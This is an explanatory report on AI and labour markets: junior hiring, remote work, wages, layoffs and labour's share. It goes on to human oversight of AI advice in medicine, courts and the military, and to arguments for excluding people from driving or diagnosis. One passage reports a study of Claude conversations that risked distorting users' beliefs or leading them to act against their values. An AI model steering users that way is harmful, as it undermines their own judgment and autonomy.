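Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. There is fairly good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter office jobs exposed to AI, but the 19 per cent figure is much less reliable as an estimate for the whole economy.

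### Remote work as the cause

Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler think researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Junior employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when the team works from home. A firm with remote staff may therefore prefer experienced workers, whether or not it uses AI.

The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to the same jobs. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, while janitors and electricians rank near the bottom. Across occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean they were identical). If a study measures only AI exposure, its estimate may therefore include the effect of remote work.

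Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They asked how much the share of jobs going to junior staff changed after 2022. In simplified form, their equation is

change in junior share = r × R + a × A + other factors

R is an occupation's suitability for remote work, A is its exposure to AI, and r and a are the effects to be estimated. The table shows how adding the other explanation changed each estimate. The figures are percentage-point changes for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average.

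| Effect on the junior share of new hires | On its own | With both included |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, comparing occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, comparing occupations within states | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, comparing groups of occupations within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, comparing groups of occupations within firms | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The effect of remote work barely changes, while the effect of AI shrinks by more than two-thirds and, in the job adverts, changes sign. By 2025, about one in 20 hires of financial analysts had switched from a junior to a senior person, compared with hires of construction carpenters.

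Lambert and Schindler also looked at what firms actually did. Among firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later moved further away from junior staff. The researchers had no equally good record of which firms had adopted AI.

According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask also found no consistent harm from AI exposure, but he found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than other new workers.

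The timing may also support the remote-work explanation. David Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, on the blog forklightning, that the junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have caused that drop. But Lambert and Schindler describe the share as dipping in 2020 and 2021 and then turning downward from late 2022, so the timing doesn't rule AI out as a cause of the later fall.

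Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied with their payroll data. Allowing for remote work reduced their gap only from 18 points to 15. Among occupations that people can't easily do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in those with higher AI exposure, a group that includes bank tellers, filing clerks and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring.

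The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler's hiring records come mostly from LinkedIn. The payroll study identifies junior workers by age, whereas they use job titles and work history. Their measure of remote work comes from real job adverts, but their measure of AI exposure is an estimate of what a language model could help with. When two measures go into the same equation, the cruder one often appears to have a weaker effect. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result.

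The bank teller example is a good reason to doubt that remote work explains everything. Remote work may still explain a large part, and it may not be independent of AI as a cause, since firms that took up remote work seem to have been more willing to adopt AI afterwards. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on work, and their evidence covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

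### Studies that find little or nothing

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains the reasoning behind an early analysis of the whole labour market by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk, so the mix of occupations should have changed since ChatGPT appeared. The lab found that the mix had stayed stable. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), and still no clear link between AI's arrival and changes in the mix of occupations.

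This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it would probably miss the losses found in the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If they were 8 per cent of an occupation and their numbers fell by 11 per cent, that alone would shrink the occupation by less than 1 per cent, which ordinary fluctuations in employment could easily hide.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu studied the group that people worry about most, using the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They looked at June to August 2026 because unemployment among new graduates is highest in summer and because they thought 2026 might be the first year that workplaces used AI enough for an effect to show. They compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and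 with young people who had no degree.

Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and that it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. When they also counted people who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job, the graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was linked to remote work.

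But the survey is small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they split it by age and occupation, so a modest rise in unemployment could go unnoticed. Unemployment is also a narrow measure of displacement, since a graduate who trained as a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

Canadian data fit the AI explanation even less well. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Statistics Canada compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, the second group should have had the larger fall.

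Hiring in jobs with a lot of programming fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. But it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Canada has also faced American tariffs and large swings in immigration, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi said it was hard to work out how AI fits in.

All these studies except Yale's rely mainly on guesses or averages about which occupations AI affects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard instead asked Danish workers about their use of AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 paper found little effect on either two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Lambert and Schindler's summary.

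Knowing who uses AI is a big advantage, but those two years ended in late 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work for hours. People and firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and the ones that do may already have been thriving. Comparing users with non-users can also hide displacement, because if a law firm with AI takes clients from a firm without it, the jobs disappear at the firm without AI.

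### What has happened to pay

The ten-task example suggested that AI might raise pay in exposed jobs before lowering it. So far, the evidence on pay is contradictory.

*Impact of AI on U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a study by the investment company Apollo, measured AI exposure by observed use. Its main result, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026), was that real wages after 2023 grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Apollo found no significant effect on employment. But only 11 of the 321 occupations it studied counted as highly exposed, and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thinks the sample was too small to be convincing.

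Indeed, the job site, found that advertised pay in jobs exposed to AI has risen by 5.7 per cent relative to other jobs since ChatGPT's release, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). The relative increase shrank to 2.4 per cent when Indeed allowed for job titles and seniority. If a company stops advertising for juniors, the average pay in its adverts goes up even though nobody has had a rise.

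Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, though their records leave out bonuses and shares. Acemoglu told CNBC that there was no convincing evidence yet of meaningful effects on wages, but that evidence of effects on entry-level jobs was mounting. He expects AI to eventually affect American wages more than employment, because the labour market is flexible and the safety net is weak.

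### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons American employers give for announced job cuts. Employers cited AI for 116,175 cuts from January to August 2026, about 22 per cent of the total, and for 120,136 by the end of September. They cited it for 54,836 in all of 2025.

These counts vary too much to measure what AI can do. Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) gives 101,743 AI-related cuts for the first half of 2026, or about 17,000 a month. In August there were 3,462, though AI had not become less capable. The totals depend on when a few large companies reorganise. In February, for example, the payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff.

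An employer's explanation is also weak evidence about any single layoff. Companies often combine AI with cost-cutting or a change of strategy, and outsiders can't tell how many jobs would have been cut anyway. An executive may prefer to tell investors that software has made staff unnecessary rather than admit that sales are poor. Critics call this "AI-washing," according to the Harvard Gazette. Some firms may also cut staff to pay for AI, even though AI has not taken over those workers' work.

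Companies don't always make the job cuts they announce. According to Business Today, Meta planned much smaller teams supported by AI, then scaled back part of the plan after resistance from employees and concerns about productivity, reliability and security.

The count can also be too low. A company that stops hiring graduates makes no announcement, and the payroll records suggest that young people are losing opportunities this way. An employer who fears bad publicity may also avoid mentioning AI.

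Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American job cuts linked to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but only 1,200 in October, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). The bank has also estimated that AI eliminates about 25,000 jobs a month where it substitutes for people and adds 9,000 where it helps them. The net loss of 16,000 is about a tenth of the jobs that employers added in October. It is also more than three times the monthly average of AI-linked job cuts, as one would expect if firms save labour mostly by not hiring.

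An OECD employer survey, also reported by People Matters, had less gloomy results. Employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. Eleven per cent had cut staff in the past year, and few of those gave AI as a major reason. Growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, though, so the survey doesn't show that AI created the extra jobs. Among employers who reported AI-related cuts, nearly half said younger workers were hit harder, while 9 per cent said older or more experienced workers were.

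### Labour's shrinking share

Pay could also fall relative to profits without any layoffs. Labour's share of output in American nonfarm businesses fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Black Enterprise reports that this was the lowest share since government records began in 1947, and Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr has also cited it as a record low.

Most of the decline in labour's share of income came too early for AI to explain it. According to Fight Back! News' *Job market strengths and weaknesses in October 2026* (2026), labour's share began to slip around 1960, fell very slowly until 2000, and has since dropped by almost 20 per cent. ChatGPT appeared 22 years into the steeper decline. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, the growth of a few very profitable companies and earlier kinds of automation, any of which could still be contributing.

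The level of labor's share of income also depends on how it is measured. Cowen's figure of 60 per cent, which includes pay in stock, is seven points higher. Statisticians also have to decide how to divide the income of self-employed people. A plumber who makes $80,000 a year earns some of it by working and some because she owns a van and tools, but her accounts don't separate the two. A different rule for splitting such incomes would change labor's share even if nobody's income changed.

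Labour's share of output can also fall because machines wear out quickly and have to be replaced, a problem the AI boom makes worse. Suppose a business produces 100 units, pays 60 to workers and spends 10 replacing worn-out machines, leaving 30 for the owners. It then buys computer chips that soon become obsolete. Output rises to 110 and replacement costs to 20, while workers and owners still get 60 and 30. Labour's share has fallen from 60 per cent to under 55, although the owners are no better off.

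AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. PJ Media quotes an estimate by Skanda Amarnath, who heads the research group Employ America, that the kinds of spending most closely tied to the AI boom contribute well over 7.5 per cent of GDP. Much of that money goes to chip and equipment makers that have high profits and few workers. As these companies make up more of the economy, labour's share falls even if every accountant and clerk keeps the same job at the same pay.

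The pessimists' models therefore predict a record low, but the old trend and a boom in data centres would also be expected to produce one. To link the low to displacement, researchers would need to show that the share fell furthest in the industries where AI had taken over the most work.

### What would separate the two views

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to have small effects this early because organisations adapt slowly. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse. A healthy labour market in 2026 is therefore compatible with both. Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in five, ten or fifteen years.

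Average wages would rise for a while under both views, so data on the occupations where AI has advanced furthest would be more useful. At an insurance company, for example, software might take over the claims clerks' forms first, then their letters and finally their phone calls. If AI is a normal technology, the clerks should gradually find other work that machines can't do, at similar pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, their pay might hold up until software takes over the phone calls, then collapse.

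Official statistics are badly suited to measuring this kind of displacement. They record a clerk's occupation, but not whether she spends her day on forms or phone calls, and many surveys lose track of her when she moves. Researchers would need records that follow the same people for years, with their tasks, hours and full pay, across all employers instead of one payroll company's clients. They would also need data on which new tasks companies give to people and which they give to AI from the start. If displaced clerks kept moving into new tasks at good wages, even in firms that had fully adopted AI, the pessimists' model would look much less likely. It would be a serious warning, even with unemployment at 4 per cent, if the new tasks went straight to machines and the clerks ended up doing automatable work for less money.

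## Do people still decide when AI advises?

Employment figures don't measure whether people are losing control over decisions. Hospitals, courts and armies that use AI usually require a person to make the final decision. How well this works depends on what that person does when the software is wrong.

To judge whether people still decide when AI advises them, it helps to measure how often they accept good advice that corrects them and how often they resist bad advice when they were right. Counting how often they overrule the AI is not enough. Suppose the software reads 100 scans and gets 95 right. A doctor who overrules it five times may have caught all five mistakes, or she may have rejected five correct readings and let every mistake through. A doctor who approves everything accepts all the good advice, but also all the bad. She signs the diagnosis, but it would have been the same without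 her judgment, so it is hard to say that she decided anything.

### How authority can pass without a transfer

In a hospital, control over diagnoses could pass from a doctor to software in five steps. At first the software recommends a diagnosis, which the doctor weighs against her own (advice). Then the hospital has the software fill in the diagnosis, and she must type a reason to change it (default). Because the software is nearly always right and the queue is long, she starts signing without opening the scans (approval without review). After some years she reads scans badly without help (loss of skill). Finally the software relies on patterns so complicated that even a skilled doctor couldn't tell a good recommendation from a bad one (inability to judge). Throughout, the hospital's rules make her responsible for every diagnosis.

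Sahoo imagines governments ending up in the same position, with people keeping their votes and formal authority while AI systems make the real choices. That is speculation about the 2040s, but researchers can already study most of the steps toward it separately.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers put the results on a common scale:

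g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

People and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than AI (g = 0.46), but worse than AI alone where AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. AI also identified birds with 73 per cent accuracy, but people reached 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust AI.

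Few of those experiments involved generative AI, so the team built an automated system that keeps adding newer ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers and find the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included AI working alone, and AI agents did the searching and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers. But the two analyses share almost no experiments, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern holds. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task.

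The experiments may understate how well people can work with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically did about 30 trials in one session, without practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with that feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the true effect could be zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

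Trials with doctors have had mixed results. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The physicians evidently didn't defer to it much, and they might have done better if they had. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone.

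If this pattern holds as AI improves, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy in more and more tasks. Institutions that care about results would then have a respectable reason to take the final say away from people.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 per cent to 46.

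The size of the fall is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because a hospital would soon stop using an AI system that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, and no patient's health depended on these readings. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

AI can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI.

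Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin disease in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

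When the AI was wrong and physicians had been right, they kept their answer about 65 per cent of the time. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but these physicians did review the AI's answer, source by source, and the review itself seems to have led some of them to give up a correct answer.

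Other studies find much less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found it in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though it seemed to make it more severe. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations, but 10 per cent of those in which the AI was wrong.

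Better AI reduces the total harm from automation bias even if people catch no more of its mistakes, but it also gives them less reason to check for mistakes.

### Approval without review

*Black Box Warning* cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. But doctors don't always copy what a machine tells them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers reading doctors' notes did little better than chance at identifying which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment beforehand. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't paste in the chatbot's conclusions, although they may have agreed with them.

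Less human review can also be an improvement. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening. According to Sánchez, AI support cut the reading workload by 44 per cent and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. Unlike the doctor who signs unopened scans, the researchers measured the results before relying on them.

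*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of how people hand personal decisions to AI. Its researchers, including two who work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, users repeatedly asked what to text a romantic partner and accepted the wording unchanged.

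Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But at 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those on software.

The researchers could seldom see whether a risky conversation led to harm. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, there were signs that users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rate is probably higher, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret what they did. Users also rated the risky conversations more favourably than average. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risk grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers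 can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

### Losing the skill to disagree

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. As Sánchez reports, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The fall of six percentage points could be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The two groups of patients may have differed, and three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts.

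A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced endoscopists the rate barely changed, from 28.3 per cent to 26.7 with AI and 27.2 afterwards. For inexperienced ones it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with AI. Afterwards it was 36.3, which was no real change once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, so the group's final figure is uncertain.

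Training with AI might even improve doctors' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. Together, these studies make lasting loss of skill a reasonable worry in colonoscopy, the only procedure they cover, but they don't establish that it happens.

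People don't always lose control when they lose a skill. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The loss matters if a person needs the skill to notice when the machine is wrong, as an endoscopist supervising AI does.

Even a fully skilled person can't see some failures in AI advice. Hundreds of American hospitals used software that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before independent researchers had tested it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily have worked out how often the software was wrong.

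Sánchez suggests why the difficulty may grow. An endoscopist can check a flagged polyp by looking at it, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If a superintelligence made the diagnosis, that reasoning might be beyond any doctor.

### Doctors, officials and soldiers

In medicine, a doctor usually makes the formal decision and often has only minutes to make it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in the GPT-4 trial spent an average of 519 seconds on a case with the model and 565 without it. The figures on how often doctors resist bad advice come mostly from experiments. Doctors do not always have the final say, as American regulators have approved a system that screens diabetics for eye disease without a specialist checking each result.

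Judges also keep formal authority. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed them to consider a software risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Judges don't simply follow the scores in bail hearings either, even though these often last only a few minutes. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011, and *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed their practice at first and then drifted back towards their old habits.

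Clerks in benefit offices seem to have less freedom. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The clerks were short of time and feared having to answer to their supervisors. Nobody knows how many of the other results were wrong, but a rate that low would reflect careful review only if the software were extraordinarily accurate. Judges are independent and must give reasons in public, which may be why they find it easier to disagree.

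People have the least time to review AI advice in military targeting. In *'Lavender'* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had used AI to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army denied that the system chose targets and said analysts had to examine each one independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because no army publishes how often its officers reject AI suggestions.

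The American military's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* notes that people still take part in all or most decisions in war, though competition between armies may change that. An officer with 20 seconds to review a target can check one fact about it, but not the reasoning that put it on the list.

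### Required review and false assurance

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them, so European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

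Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in courts and public benefits, but the act exempts military systems. Makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

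Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most ask people to do something they can't do reliably, so the requirement gives false assurance. An agency can adopt a doubtful system because a person will check it, and then blame that person when the system fails. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then judge the agency's case.

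The medical evidence supports Green's point about awareness. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect them. Green's argument is a good reason to test human review but a weaker reason to drop it, because a clerk who can change a result at least gives a claimant somebody to argue with.

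### Friction, samples and deference

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, wants designers to add what she calls strategic friction. She told CBS News that technology companies try to remove every obstacle, but that an obstacle in the right place can draw attention to something people would otherwise miss. Software advising a doctor might, for example, withhold its answer until she has written her own. This would keep her skills in use, which would also address Mitchell's worry that nobody will be able to repair a failing system once people have lost the skill.

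But Chanda and colleagues used that procedure, and physicians still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Friction also takes time, so a hospital under pressure will be tempted to remove it.

Another approach is to have people review a sample properly instead of pretending that they review everything. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month with AI. Experienced staff could take 200 cases at random and decide them without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, they should find about four mistakes and could estimate the error rate. A check like this would have quickly exposed the problems with the sepsis software. But it is poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has about an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. The other 9,800 cases also get no review, so the people affected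 would need a way to appeal. Sampling also works only as long as staff can recognise a right answer.

The most direct reply is that letting a better judge decide may be fine. Patients do it whenever they follow a doctor's advice, and *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deference as a loss of power in itself. The results of Vaccaro and colleagues also support this reply. If AI is better at a task and people tend to make its answers worse, insisting that a person have the last word may lead to deaths. The reply is persuasive where someone has measured the AI's record and can withdraw its authority if the record gets worse. Patients can change doctors, but a hospital may have to keep its software if its staff can no longer read scans.

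Deference also makes more sense for questions of fact than for questions of value. Software may estimate better than any judge how likely a defendant is to miss his trial. A judge can reasonably accept that estimate but must still decide how high the chance has to be to justify jailing someone who has not been convicted. That decision depends on what a society owes the defendant, and a record of accurate predictions doesn't qualify the software to make it.

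## How people could be shut out of an activity

Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, and people still run races. Being outperformed by a machine doesn't by itself stop people from taking part in an activity. But a law could exclude them, the pace could become too fast for them, or machines could produce more than anyone can follow. People might also lack the tools their competitors use, or the activity could move to a place open only to machines.

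### Driving when machines are safer

The best-developed argument for banning people from an activity concerns driving. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) start from the idea that a person may risk her own life but has much less right to risk other people's without their consent. The public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because people need to travel, but it doesn't accept the needless danger that drunk driving adds. Once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, anyone who drives also adds needless danger. Human drivers would then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots", and Sparrow and Howard think the law should forbid them to drive.

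Sparrow and Howard describe two kinds of lawsuit that could lead to a ban on human driving. A pedestrian hit by a car that could have driven itself might sue the owner who was steering it, and show that the software would probably have avoided the crash. Or she might sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. Sparrow and Howard also expect driverless cars to be cheaper to insure, hire and build, so human driving might decline before any ban. Insurance might have less effect than they suggest, because a careful driver doesn't crash more often when her neighbours stop driving. She would pay more than they do, but not necessarily more than she pays now, unless courts began to treat human drivers more harshly.

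The largest set of evidence on whether machines already drive more safely than people comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in and around Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Sparrow and Howard's argument depends on the danger to others, and the cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists.

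These are the company's own figures, although Quartz (2026) reported that the research had passed peer review. Quartz also noted that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to snowy country roads. The data also can't show much about deaths alone, because Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

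The comparison is also with an average that includes drunk and reckless drivers. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a few dangerous drivers cause most deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. They think governments should base their decisions on the total number of deaths. A reduction of more than 80 per cent probably means the cars are safer than most careful drivers too, but we can't be certain of that from a comparison with the average.

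On the streets where Waymo operates, the main premise of the argument looks close to true, but no American state has banned human driving. Sparrow and Howard had doubted that governments could win support for an outright ban, because people keep cars for about ten years and some love driving. They thought governments were more likely to require all new cars to drive themselves, with no option of manual control. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (Bhargava and Berkey, 2016) defends a ban on making and selling new conventional cars, partly by analogy with compulsory vaccination.

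Such a ban would stop people from driving on public roads, but it might help more people travel, because driverless cars could carry those who are too old, too young or too disabled to drive. Someone who loves driving would lose something real, but she could still drive on a private track, where she would endanger only people who had agreed to be there.

### Doctors and malpractice law

Liability can push people out of an activity without a ban. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that American malpractice law could do this to doctors who diagnose disease. A doctor is negligent if her care falls below the standard the law expects of her profession. Froomkin and colleagues expect courts to make the use of software part of that standard once it is demonstrably better than doctors at a kind of diagnosis. A hospital that relied on its doctors alone could then lose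 a malpractice suit if one of them missed a tumour.

A doctor who used the software would still take a serious legal risk if she overruled it. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 85 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 18 or 19 cases out of 100. The software will be right in about 14 of these and the doctor in about 4. A patient's lawyer could tell the jury that when this doctor overrules the software, she is wrong about three-quarters of the time. If she never overrules it, the hospital may see no reason to keep paying her to check the cases.

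Froomkin and colleagues expect demand for such specialists and the number of training posts to shrink. They also fear that this could make diagnosis worse. Software learns from past cases, and if nearly all of those cases come from its own diagnoses, a mistake it makes consistently may never show up, because there are few other diagnoses to compare. They would therefore change the standard of care to require a doctor's meaningful participation. They admit that it would be expensive for hospitals to pay for both the machine and the doctor, and that required review often fails to catch a machine's mistakes.

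English courts might move more slowly. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that an English doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion is logical. Berz argues that doctors don't have to use software or follow its advice just because it gets better average results. That duty arises only once health institutions have endorsed the software and doctors can find out enough about how it works to judge its advice. This is a good reason to expect delay, but the outcome that Froomkin and colleagues predict is still possible. English courts already expect a doctor who departs from official guidelines to explain why, and the guidelines could one day recommend the software.

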